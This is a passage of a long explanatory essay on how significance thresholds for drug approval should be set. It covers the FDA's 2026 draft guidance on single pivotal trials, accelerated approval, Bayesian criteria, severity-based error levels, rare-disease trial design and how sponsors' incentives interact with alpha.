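The value of a second trial depends heavily on how many of the drugs entering phase 3 work. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 of these drugs if every trial had 90% power at a one-sided threshold of 0.025, and the FDA had no other evidence and approved every drug that passed.

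| Drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved | Share of approvals that are ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 50% | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.08% |
| 10% | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 10% | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs work, the second trial keeps out 12 ineffective drugs but also 45 effective ones. Even a free second trial would then be worthwhile only if approving an ineffective drug did at least 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. If one drug in ten works, the second trial keeps out 22 ineffective drugs and nine effective ones, so it is worthwhile even if approving an ineffective drug does only half as much harm as rejecting an effective one.

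Keeping out an ineffective drug by requiring a second trial costs more when more of the drugs work. If companies run the second trial only after the first succeeds, and half of the drugs work, it takes 38 second trials to keep out one ineffective drug. Those trials cost between $1.1 billion and $5.7 billion in total on Prasad and Makary's figures. If one in ten drugs works, it takes five second trials, which cost between $150 million and $770 million in total.

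Success rates vary widely between fields. Yoo and colleagues cite estimates that a drug entering phase 3 has a 36% chance of approval if it is for cancer, 62% for heart disease and 75% for an infection. Approval rates also depend on the power of the trials and the regulator's standards, so they don't equal the share of drugs that work. But the differences are large enough that any single default, whether one trial or two, would suit some fields poorly.

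A second trial also gives a better estimate of the benefit and more information about side effects. The FDA notes in its draft that a trial can be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe. In that case, the agency may ask for a larger or additional trial.

### The revised guidance

The FDA issued its draft in June 2026, replacing an earlier draft from 2019. It sets out two ways to win approval with a single trial:

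1. The trial is adequate and well controlled, and the company also has strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects this to come from other well-controlled trials, of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs.
2. The trial is "highly persuasive", and evidence from earlier phases is enough to support it. Such a trial would typically measure an important outcome such as death or permanent disability. It would also have consistent results across different outcomes and groups of patients, and very little missing data.

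On the second route, if an encouraging phase 2 trial has already persuaded the FDA that a drug has an even chance of working, the same trial can't be counted again as confirmation to raise those odds.

Companies can still run two trials, and the FDA may recommend it, for example if the first trial left out older patients who are likely to use the drug. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the draft guidance may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

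In the draft, the FDA also says that the right significance level for a single trial depends on the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. When that probability is low, a one-sided 0.025 may let through too many ineffective drugs. For example, in the table, 2.7% of approvals based on one trial at 0.025 are ineffective drugs if half of the drugs tested work. To keep the same share when only one in ten works, the FDA would need a one-sided level of about 0.003.

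The FDA may also accept a level looser than 0.025, particularly for serious or rare diseases without good treatments. It says the choice should depend on factors that affect the "consequences of false positive and false negative conclusions", and on whether a larger trial is feasible. Prior odds and the costs of the two errors determined the threshold for the shop's checkout page, so the FDA's reasoning here matches that of people who want looser thresholds for product tests. But the draft gives no alternative levels or method for calculating them. Arnold & Porter suggested that companies ask the FDA for examples of when it would accept a looser level or demand a stricter one.

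### Where the policy stands in December 2026

The law has not changed. The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not bind the FDA or anyone else. The comment period closed on 22 September, according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade column in Clinical Supply Leader.

Both officials who announced the policy have left their posts. Makary resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and the government named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). A company planning a trial now will probably submit its results to different leaders, and the draft advises companies to discuss a single-trial plan with the FDA before they start.

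A company that also wants to sell its drug in Europe must satisfy the European Medicines Agency. The agency has accepted applications based on one trial since 2001, but only if the trial is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is "considerably stronger than p<0.05". Australia has adopted the same guideline. Clinical Supply Leader reports that in September 2026 the European agency's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. A company may therefore design its single trial to pass a much stricter test than the FDA's so that it can use the result in Europe too.

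### Accelerated approval

The FDA can also act on incomplete evidence through accelerated approval, which began in 1992. This lets it approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients do benefit. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that drugs often reach the market this way after a single pivotal trial, and that cancer drugs have long been the leading example.

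Accelerated approval doesn't loosen alpha, and the FDA still requires substantial evidence. But that evidence can be about the surrogate, which adds uncertainty about whether a change in it will help patients. Blood counts were a good guide for imatinib, but extra heartbeats were a bad one in CAST. Surrogates for the same disease can also differ in how well they track survival. Yoo and colleagues cite reviews of glioblastoma trials that found survival was strongly associated with the share of patients whose disease had not worsened after six months, but not with the share whose tumours shrank.

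A stricter significance level does little about this risk. Suppose half of the drugs truly improve the surrogate, and a third of those don't help patients (an invented figure). If approval takes one trial with 90% power, 35% of the approved drugs won't help patients at a one-sided level of 0.025, and 33% won't at 0.001. Nearly all of these failures come from the surrogate, so a trial that measures survival would prevent far more of them than a lower p-value on tumour size.

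In principle, accelerated approval resembles launching a product change while keeping some users on the old version. Patients get a promising drug years earlier, and the regulator can withdraw it if the confirmatory trial fails. Both work only if somebody finds out about the failure and acts on it. A company already selling the drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients who can get the drug from a doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. If the drug is ineffective and the confirmatory trial finishes five years late, patients will take it for five more years and may miss a better one.

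The one-trial default raises a similar problem for ordinary approvals. Prasad and Makary said the FDA would introduce it alongside a programme to collect better data on drugs already in use. Such data can reveal common side effects, but they are much less reliable for showing that a drug works, because doctors don't choose at random which patients receive it.

### Bayesian trials

A company can also propose a trial without a fixed alpha. In January 2026 the FDA issued a separate draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's result with a prior. Under the June draft, the company and the FDA should agree on the prior and the criterion for success when they design the trial. That criterion can use the probability that the drug works, given the prior and the data, instead of a p-value.

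Suppose the standard is a 97.5% probability that the drug is better than a placebo. If the prior treats effects of every size as equally likely, this is the same as a one-sided test at 0.025. If the prior is centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the trial's standard error, the result must be at least 2.77 standard errors above zero, a one-sided level of 0.003. If earlier trials justify centring the same prior on a benefit of one standard error, the result need only be 1.77 standard errors above zero, a one-sided level of 0.038.

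The required probability is the same in all three cases, but the equivalent alpha varies more than tenfold. A company that could choose the prior after seeing its data could in effect choose its own threshold, so agreeing on the prior in advance matters as much in a Bayesian trial as fixing alpha does in an ordinary one.

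## Error levels calculated from how serious a disease is

In its June draft, the FDA said that the level for a single trial should depend on the consequences of each error, but it gave no way to calculate one. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) had already proposed a method. The paper used public data on the harm each disease does to find the best level for drugs against 25 leading causes of death in the United States. The one-sided levels ranged from 1.1% for chronic kidney disease to 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. On the same scale, the usual standard for a drug trial is 2.5%, and the p = 0.2 proposed for product tests is 10%.

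### From deaths and disability to a level

Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a drug either works or doesn't, as in the simple model of the checkout page. A drug that works improves the outcome by one eighth of a standard deviation, while one that doesn't has side effects and no benefit. They treated the two possibilities as equally likely and looked for the trial that would do patients the least harm on average, ignoring financial costs.

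They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The US Burden of Disease Study gives each condition a weight on this scale, such as 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Adding up the weights of everyone living with a disease gives its "years lived with disability". The severity of the disease is then

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

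Suppose 20 people die of a disease in a year and 80 live with it, at an average weight of 0.3. The severity is (20 + 80 × 0.3)/100, or 0.44. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

This severity is the harm to each patient when the FDA rejects a drug that works. To estimate the harm of approving a useless drug, Montazerhodjat and Lo did the same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. They got 0.07 and used it for every drug.

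The trial also does harm, because patients who take a useless drug suffer its side effects, and a larger trial delays an effective drug for everybody. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each extra patient per group adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting the drug outright, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group does 4% as much harm as a rejection.

Let *q* be the probability that the drug works, *F* the harm per patient of a false approval, *M* the harm per patient of a missed one, *N* the number of people with the disease and *n* the number in each group. The expected harm is

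(1 − *q*) × *F* × (alpha × *N* + *n*) + *q* × *M* × *N* × (1 − power + 0.00004*n*)

The best trial uses the *n* and alpha that make this smallest. Once *n* is fixed, the cutoff is *d*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*, as derived earlier for an idea that either works or does nothing. For pancreatic cancer the best *n* is 1,027, which makes *d* 2.83. If the two errors were equally harmful, the cutoff would be half of *d*, or 1.42 standard errors. But a missed approval is about ten times as harmful as a false approval, so *k* is about 0.1 and the cutoff falls to 0.59. The drug passes if it beats the placebo by at least about a fifth of the hoped-for benefit.

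With the same number of patients, a level of 2.5% would give 81% power instead of 98.8%. Among 1,000 such drugs, half of which work, about 90 more that work and 127 more that don't would pass at the looser level. The looser level is better if missing a working drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

### Results for 25 diseases

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best one-sided level |
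|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Five of the 25 diseases have a best level of 10% or looser, and five have one stricter than 2.5%. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

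The strict levels are mostly due to the size of the trials. Prostate cancer has so many patients that the best trial is very large, and large trials require very low p-values in this model, as they did in Habibzadeh's. The best level for a prostate drug would be 6.2% if its trial were as small as the one for pancreatic cancer, and the best level for a pancreatic drug would be about 5% if its trial were as large as the one for prostate cancer. The prostate cancer result is therefore only weak evidence that the FDA is too lenient with such drugs. The claim that levels should be looser for deadlier diseases is much better supported, because it holds at any trial size.

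### What the result for pancreatic cancer assumes

Montazerhodjat and Lo pointed out that the best level depends on their 50% prior. If 60% of pancreatic drugs worked, the best level would be 51.2%. The cutoff would then be slightly below zero, so a drug could pass even if its patients did a little worse than those on the placebo. The next table gives this figure and the levels that the same formulas imply for lower priors.

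| Share of drugs that work | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| 36% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 51.2% | 1.9% |

Ethical rules for trials require real uncertainty about which treatment is better, but that doesn't mean the prior has to be 50%. Yoo and colleagues cited a 36% chance of approval for cancer drugs that enter phase 3. If about that share of drugs work, the best significance level for pancreatic cancer is roughly half the headline figure, though still six times the usual level.

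The method also counts the harm of missing a working drug as the entire burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. This assumption is less obvious but matters even more. Most new cancer drugs are not cures, and the trial looks for an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug would relieve a quarter of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best level is 7.0%, and if it would relieve a tenth, the best level is 3.6%. So with a 50% prior and a drug of modest benefit, the method gives a level close to the convention it was meant to replace.

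### What a false approval costs

The figure of 0.07 covers only side effects. It is too low in some respects and too high in another, since the model assigns side effects to every useless drug, when many are harmless.

A useless drug can take the place of a better one. Montazerhodjat and Lo mostly exclude this by assumption. Where a treatment exists, they assume that the trial compares the new drug with it, and that at worst the new drug matches it and adds side effects. In practice a new drug may be less effective than the old one, or may have beaten only a placebo. A useless drug can also keep patients out of trials of something better. If a false approval had a one in ten chance of depriving a pancreatic cancer patient of a treatment that worked, its harm would double from 0.07 to 0.14, and the best significance level would fall from 27.9% to 13%. This risk matters least for diseases with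 no other treatment to displace. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long that accounts for existing treatments and the chance that a better one will arrive.

Toxic drugs can also block later progress. Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, point out that this is a particular problem when a later trial adds a drug to the standard treatment instead of replacing it. If the standard treatment already includes a toxic drug that doesn't work, patients may not tolerate another.

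The model doesn't account for patients' trust in approved drugs. At a significance level of 27.9%, 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless, compared with 3% if the same trials used 2.5%. Patients who learned this might reasonably doubt approved drugs for other diseases too. The harm from this lost trust could be large relative to the harm in the model, because only about 23,000 people have pancreatic cancer at any time, while almost nine million have ischaemic heart disease. On the model's figures, one false approval in pancreatic cancer does as much harm as one in every 670 heart disease patients giving up a drug that works.

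That comparison shows that a calculation done one disease at a time can miss harm to people with other diseases, and that this harm matters most when the disease in the calculation is rare. It doesn't show that anyone would give up a heart drug. A regulator could limit the harm by labelling unproven drugs clearly, if doctors and patients took notice of the label.

### Does the model understate the cost of caution?

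The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the model erred in the opposite direction. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he called the paper excellent but argued that it underestimates the cost of being too strict, for three reasons:

1. It takes the supply of new drugs as given. Larger trials cost more, so companies will develop fewer drugs. Even a false approval has the advantage of rewarding research.
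2. It ends with the decision. Testing continues after an approval, so false approvals are eventually corrected, but companies hardly ever return to a rejected drug.
3. It treats all patients with a disease alike. Some people are severely disabled by a disease that is mild on average, and would accept more risk.

The first point correctly identifies the omission, but it is a poor argument for this method. A conventional trial at 2.5% with 90% power would need 1,345 patients per group to detect the same effect. Montazerhodjat and Lo's best trials are larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases, so adopting them would make most trials more expensive. Tetenov argued that looser levels could also attract worse drugs, and the table of priors shows how quickly the best level tightens when fewer drugs work.

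The second point holds better for dangerous drugs than for useless ones. Doctors' reports can reveal an unusual side effect, but they rarely reveal that a drug does nothing. Even the deaths that encainide and flecainide caused went unnoticed until the CAST trial. Tabarrok is right, though, that a rejected drug seldom gets another chance; streptokinase did, but it needed 33 trials.

Tabarrok's third point led him to favor a regulator that would publish its assessment of each drug, as a consumer magazine does, and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. He wanted large trials, because they produce good information, and a low threshold for approval. This fits Jeffrey's view that a scientist should report probabilities and let each user decide. The proposal works only if patients and doctors choose well, which Tabarrok conceded is debatable.

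### Asking patients with heart failure

A researcher can ask patients how bad the possible harms are instead of inferring this from national statistics. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which patients with heart failure chose between imaginary devices. The devices differed in how much longer patients would live, how active they could be, and how likely the device was to kill them or cause complications. Their choices show how much risk patients will accept for a given benefit.

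The study's next example was a device with an even chance of working. If it worked, it would give patients one more year of life, though with marked limits on physical activity. It would raise the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by ten points, whether or not it worked. Approving a useless device was 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one, based on the patients' valuations. With 600 patients per group, the best significance level was 3.2%, with power of 83.2%.

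This is barely looser than 2.5%, because the patients' ratio of 3.5 is fairly close to the 4.8 calculated earlier for a 2.5% level when half of the options work. If only a third of such devices worked, the best level would be 1.8%.

Small changes to the device made a big difference:

| Change from the basic device | Best one-sided level |
|---|---|
| No extra risk of death | 4.5% |
| Extra risk of death of 1 point instead of 0.5 | 2.0% |
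| Extra risk of complications of 5 points instead of 10 | 7.7% |
| Extra risk of complications of 12.5 points | 1.3% |
| Extra life of 0.8 years instead of 1 | 0.4% |
| Extra life of 0.7 years | Reject without a trial |

In the last row, patients wouldn't want the device even if it worked as promised, so there is nothing to test.

The patients also disagreed. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best level was 9.4%, almost the same as p = 0.2. For a risk-averse group, the device was not worth testing. The 3.2% is therefore a compromise that suits neither group, which supports Tabarrok's third point. If the device were approved at 9.4% with honest information about its risks, the cautious patients could still decline it, whereas rejecting it would prevent the others from choosing it.

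Device makers and the FDA funded the study and employed several of its authors. The makers would benefit from a looser level, but the result is so close to the convention that there is little sign their interest affected it. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested using the calculated level as one input to a decision and having panels that include patients' groups help set the costs.

### When there are too few patients

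Some diseases are so rare that no trial can reach the usual error rates in a reasonable time. Parmar and colleagues propose making compromises in a set order. Investigators should first look for more patients, by working with other countries, admitting a wider range of people or following them for longer. Next they should choose a treatment that differs greatly from the standard one and an outcome that carries more information. They should relax alpha only after these steps, and only slightly, and should avoid cutting power below 80%.

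They protect power because a rare disease may get only one trial in five or ten years. If three trials each test a good treatment with 50% power, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, but a single trial with 80% power has only an 80% chance. In one search, they found 632 published phase 3 trials in breast cancer and eight in osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer. They argue that false positives, by contrast, accumulate in common diseases, where patients may take several useless treatments, while patients with a rare disease will take at most one.

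The argument about power is stronger than the one about false positives. A shortage of other trials for a disease doesn't make a useless drug any better for the patients who take it. And if no further trial is likely for ten years, nobody will correct a false positive either. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula, the number of patients multiplies the harm of both errors, so rarity alone doesn't change the ratio of the two harms.

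Rarity raises the best error level indirectly, by making the best trial smaller. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus have nearly the same severity (0.06 and 0.07), but the first has 32 million patients and a best level of 1.5%, while the second has 15,000 patients and a best level of 4.5%. Above about 200,000 patients, the number of patients hardly affects the level.

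Parmar and colleagues applied their advice to EURAMOS-1, an international osteosarcoma trial. Its original plan required 576 patients and assumed that the new treatment would cut the rate of relapses and other bad outcomes by 37%, which they considered optimistic. Assuming a more realistic 30% cut would raise the requirement to 929 patients. Six more months of follow-up would lower it to 820, switching from a two-sided to a one-sided 5% significance level would then lower it to 646, and relaxing the one-sided level to 8% would lower it further to 527.

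Switching to a one-sided test doubles the chance of adopting a useless treatment, from 2.5% to 5%, though they present the switch as a matter of logic, since nobody would adopt a treatment that did worse. Raising the level all the way from 2.5% to 8% cuts the number of patients needed by 36% but more than triples that chance. This is still more honest than the original plan, which justified its small sample with an optimistic assumption of a large effect.

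A second argument for looser levels is that patients have to wait while a trial runs. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018) compared two treatments for severe haemophilia, a bleeding disorder. Patients receive a clotting factor either only when they bleed or regularly to prevent bleeding. About 200 new patients appear each year, and one in five joins the trial. Over 20 years, the best plan was a trial of 46 patients with a level of about 36%, worth an expected $141 million to society. A more conventional trial, with 268 patients and a level of 2.5%, was worth $109 million.

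The significance level accounts for almost none of that difference. The larger trial would take nearly seven years, during which more than a thousand patients outside it would keep receiving the old treatment. If a trial of that size were run, the best level would be 0.7%, stricter than the convention. The 36% level is so loose because earlier studies already favoured prevention, with an expected benefit worth $96,000 per patient against an extra cost of $61,000. Adopting prevention without a trial would have been worth about $140 million. This is an argument for acting on good existing evidence, and it would also apply to a common disease.

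### A long series of small trials

It may be better to optimise a series of trials than a single one. Researchers who study a rare cancer for 15 years can run two large trials or eight small ones, and each winning treatment becomes the standard that the next one must beat. Le Deley, Ballman and colleagues (2012), in *Taking the long view*, simulated such series and favoured smaller trials with looser significance levels. But they modelled each new treatment's effect relative to the current standard, so gains could multiply from trial to trial without limit. Le Deley and others later judged this too optimistic.

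The corrected simulation appears in *Randomised controlled trial designs in the setting of rare diseases* (Bayar, Le Teuff and colleagues, 2015). It gives each new treatment its own death rate, so a good standard treatment is harder to beat. The treatments resemble those in 698 past randomised trials with over 200,000 patients. On average, a new treatment lowered the death rate by 5%, and one in fifty at least halved it. Bayar and colleagues compared significance levels of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, with different numbers of trials, and ran each combination 5,000 times. They measured the gain in survival after 15 years and the risk of ending with a worse treatment than at the start. Among the designs with a risk below 1%, they counted the one with the largest gain as the best.

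The next table is for a cancer with a median survival of one year and 100 new trial patients a year. The conventional design is two trials of 650 patients with a significance threshold of 2.5%.

| New treatments | Best design | Gain (risk) | Gain (risk) of conventional design |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in past trials | 8 trials of 88 patients at 20% | 48.6% (0.82%) | 26.3% (0.16%) |
| More promising | 7 trials of 114 at 20% | 56.9% (0.20%) | 31.9% (0.12%) |
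| Less promising | 6 trials of 150 at 5% | 33.3% (0.84%) | 21.9% (0.16%) |
| No better on average | 4 trials of 275 at 5% | 20.1% (0.86%) | 14.9% (0.12%) |

In the first row, median survival rises from 12 months to almost 18 with the best design and to about 15 with the conventional one. The eight small trials also enrol about half as many patients, because each trial follows its patients for a year before the next begins.

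Most of the gain comes from trying more treatments, but small trials need the looser level to be useful. A trial with 88 patients has roughly a one in four chance of detecting a treatment that cuts the death rate by 30% if the significance level is 2.5%, and a two in three chance if it is 20%. The risk stays low because the next good treatment can easily beat a useless one that won an earlier trial. Bing had much the same reason to run many small tests, and the same need for a steady supply of ideas.

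The researchers must also correctly predict how effective new treatments will be. If they use the 20% design and new treatments are on average no better than old ones, the risk of ending up worse off rises to 6%. The gain is still 27.6%, more than under any design that meets the 1% limit, so whether the higher risk is acceptable depends on how much worse a loss is than a missed gain. The simulation also counts only deaths, so it ignores the harm of adopting a treatment that is equally effective but more toxic or expensive. Including that harm would favour a stricter level. Bayar and colleagues found no major advantage to a looser level in cancers with a better outlook or very few trial patients.

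A later version by Bayar, Le Teuff and colleagues (2017), in *Interim analysis and treatment selection in time-to-event randomized trials in rare diseases*, allowed trials to stop early or to compare two new treatments at once. They ran 288 scenarios with error levels from 2.5% to 20%. For series with two groups per trial, 20% was best in 46% of the scenarios, 10% in 13%, 5% in 24% and 2.5% in 16%. So the usual level is rarely the best for a rare cancer, but no single looser level can replace it.

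### Differences within medicine

The best significance levels for two diseases can differ by more than the conventional levels for medicine and product testing do. Moving from the usual level for a drug trial to p = 0.2 makes a false positive four times as likely. The best levels for pancreatic and prostate cancer differ by a factor of 23, and by at least 22 for every prior in the earlier table, as long as both diseases have the same prior. With trials of equal size, the factor is only four to five, which is still slightly larger than the gap between the two conventions.

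Accounting for the seriousness of a disease can even justify a looser threshold for a drug than for a product feature. In the model of eBay's tests, a feature should have to pass a one-sided 5% threshold if launching it costs as much as a 0.18% lift in revenue would earn. A drug for pancreatic cancer should have to pass a 14.7% threshold if 36% of such drugs work and a success relieves the whole burden of the disease. If a success relieves only a tenth of the burden, the drug should face a stricter test than the feature.

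## Who sets the threshold and who bears the error

The calculations for different diseases balanced one harm to patients against another. But companies decide which drugs to test, and a company profits from approval whether or not its drug works, while patients bear most of the harm if it doesn't. An online shop that tests its own checkout page bears much more of the cost of its mistakes, because it pays for the upkeep of a useless page and loses sales if the page drives customers away. The choice of threshold should therefore take into account who bears the errors as well as the relative harm of each, because people who gain from a false positive will try harder to get one when the threshold is loose.

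### The threshold as a filter

Suppose a phase 3 trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion to the company sponsoring the drug. Suppose also that the sponsor knows the drug is useless. The drug's chance of passing the trial then equals the one-sided alpha.

| One-sided alpha | Expected income from a useless drug | Expected profit after paying for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | $25 million | −$25 million |
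| 0.05 | $50 million | 0 |
| 0.10 (two-sided 0.20) | $100 million | $50 million |
| 0.20 | $200 million | $150 million |

The sponsor breaks even when alpha equals the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 0.05 here. It therefore runs the trial at an alpha of 0.10 or 0.20, but not at 0.025.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) uses this ratio to explain why regulators control false positives first and worry about missed improvements second. If alpha is below the ratio, a sponsor that knows its drug is useless never submits it. Repeating the trial until one succeeds doesn't help the sponsor, because every attempt loses money on average. Lowering alpha further has no benefit in this model, because those sponsors already stay out, and it makes more good drugs fail.

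The filter matters most when useless ideas are plentiful. Tetenov argued that anyone could invent thousands of worthless education reforms, while good ideas are scarce. Suppose sponsors could test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each sponsor knows which kind it has. At a one-sided threshold of 0.025 and 90% power, only the good drugs enter trials, and 90 of them pass. At 0.10, with trials of the same size, all 1,000 enter, and about 98 good drugs and 90 useless ones pass. The useless share of approvals rises from zero to 48%. Assuming that all 1,000 drugs enter at either threshold would understate this increase, because it would put the starting share at 20%.

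Requiring a second trial gives sponsors much less reason to test useless drugs. If the sponsor runs it only after the first succeeds, testing a useless drug is profitable on average only when approval is worth at least $82 billion, compared with $2 billion under the one-trial default that the FDA announced in 2026.

### How much is approval worth?

Tetenov estimated a break-even level of 14.9%, much looser than the convention, by dividing the $119.2 million cost of an average phase 3 trial by the $802 million that an average approved drug earned. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sold 5.5 times as much as the average, so their break-even level is 2.7%. On these figures, a two-sided threshold of 0.20 (0.10 one-sided) would still deter a sponsor whose useless drug would earn an average amount if approved, but not one whose useless drug could become a bestseller.

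The model should use the profit from a *useless* drug that wins approval, and the $802 million is a rough substitute for it. That figure is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier analysis found to be about equal to average profit. If doctors noticed that the drug was useless and sales were half as large, the average break-even level would be about 30%. But sales of encainide and flecainide before CAST showed that doctors may not notice.

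The break-even level also depends on which costs the sponsor can still avoid. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets sponsors choose the size of their trials and counts a median of $648 million in fixed costs for a cancer drug. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, it calculates a break-even level between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of that is the fixed costs divided by the revenue, which gives 0.13. But a sponsor that learns only after phase 2 that its drug is useless has already spent most of the fixed costs. With Tetenov's cost figure for phase 3 alone, the break-even level would be 0.024.

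Hossain and colleagues were more worried about the good drugs that a strict significance level keeps out of trials. A sponsor that thinks its drug has a one in ten chance of working has an 11% chance of passing at 0.025, so it will pay for a $50 million trial only if approval is worth at least $444 million. At 0.10, with the same number of patients, approval needs to be worth only $267 million. Regulators can easily overlook this drawback because they never see the cheap but effective drugs that nobody tested. Hossain and colleagues found that 0.05 suited drugs with roughly the median revenue in their field, and that drugs with lower revenue needed a looser level.

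### Sponsors who aren't sure

The weakest assumption in the example is that the sponsor knows its drug is useless, since most sponsors presumably have some hope that theirs works. With a threshold of 0.025, a $50 million trial, a $1 billion prize and 90% power, any sponsor that thinks its drug has at least a 3% chance of working will run the trial. If every drug tested had only that 3% chance, 49% of approved drugs would be useless.

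*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) derives the general formula for this worst case and applies it to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, with a trial cost of $200 million and a profit of $800 million if a useless drug is approved. The table shows the largest possible share of approved drugs that are useless when companies care only about average profit. The row for one trial at 0.05 is a new calculation with the same formula.

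| Rule (two-sided levels) | Effective drug earns $1 billion | Earns $25 billion | Earns $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both below 0.05 | 0.25% | 7% | 14% |
| One trial below 0.01 | 2% | 39% | 56% |
| One trial below 0.05 | 10% | 78% | 87% |
| Two trials, either below 0.05 | 20% | 89% | 94% |

These are upper limits, and the true shares could be far lower. A sponsor certain that its drug was useless would not run a trial under any of the four rules, because its break-even level is 25%. The danger comes from sponsors that gamble on a drug that is unlikely to work but would be worth $50 billion if it did. Risk-averse companies gamble less often, and strong risk aversion lowers the limit in the top right cell from 14% to 5%.

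Shi and colleagues suggested that the FDA might loosen its significance level for less lucrative drugs. That could conflict with setting levels by the seriousness of the disease, since a bestselling drug for a deadly cancer would get a looser level based on the disease but a stricter one based on sales. The regulator would also need an honest sales forecast from a company that has a reason to understate sales.

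Subsidies create a similar conflict. Tetenov pointed out that a regulator can change the costs and rewards instead of alpha, as the US Orphan Drug Act does by making drugs for rare conditions cheaper to develop and more profitable. But if a subsidy pays half of the $50 million, the break-even level falls from 5% to 2.5%. Subsidising trials for rare diseases therefore weakens the filter, and raising alpha would weaken it further.

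### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A threshold gives the sponsor either the full reward or nothing. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) considers rewards that depend on the strength of the evidence. Such a reward keeps out sponsors who know their drugs are useless only if it is no larger than the cost of entry multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. The Bayes factor in an always-valid product test is an e-value.

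*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to sponsors who can stop whenever they like. As with the Bayes factor, a useless drug has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching a level of 20, and at most a one in 100 chance of reaching 100. So a regulator could allow limited sales worth $500 million at level 20, and wider sales worth another $2.5 billion at level 100. A useless drug would earn at most $25 million on average from each stage, so the two stages together would at most cover the $50 million cost of entry.

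This resembles accelerated approval, except that the size of the market depends on the strength of the evidence. The scheme makes testing useless drugs unprofitable, but a sponsor's honest mistake can still harm patients in the limited market. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) instead proposes a menu of contracts, designed so that a sponsor's choice reveals what it privately knows and sets the threshold that suits its drug.

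The same reasoning explains when a trial with several chances of success needs a stricter level. Suppose one $50 million trial could win approval for four separate uses of a drug, each worth $1 billion. With a level of 0.025 for each use, a useless drug would bring in an expected $100 million. The regulator would have to lower the level to 0.0125 to remove the profit. If each use required its own $50 million trial, no correction would be necessary. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the correction should be larger when additional hypotheses cost less to test.

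### Product teams have sponsors too

A company that tests its own website bears the losses from its mistakes, but the employees who run the tests may not. Suppose one more test takes a designer an hour, worth $100, and a launch brings her credit worth $10,000 in pay and promotion. She breaks even if a useless idea has a 1% chance of passing. At a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the chance is 2.5% and her expected credit from testing a useless idea is $250. At 0.20, it is $1,000. Product tests take so little time that no practical threshold would deter her from testing useless ideas.

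She can also improve her odds by measuring many metrics and reporting the best, or by choosing when to stop the test. Extra metrics on a dashboard cost nothing, so under Viviano and colleagues' argument, testing many of them requires a correction. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey address the same problem in academic research, where significant results bring larger rewards, and propose critical values that allow for researchers' attempts to reach significance.

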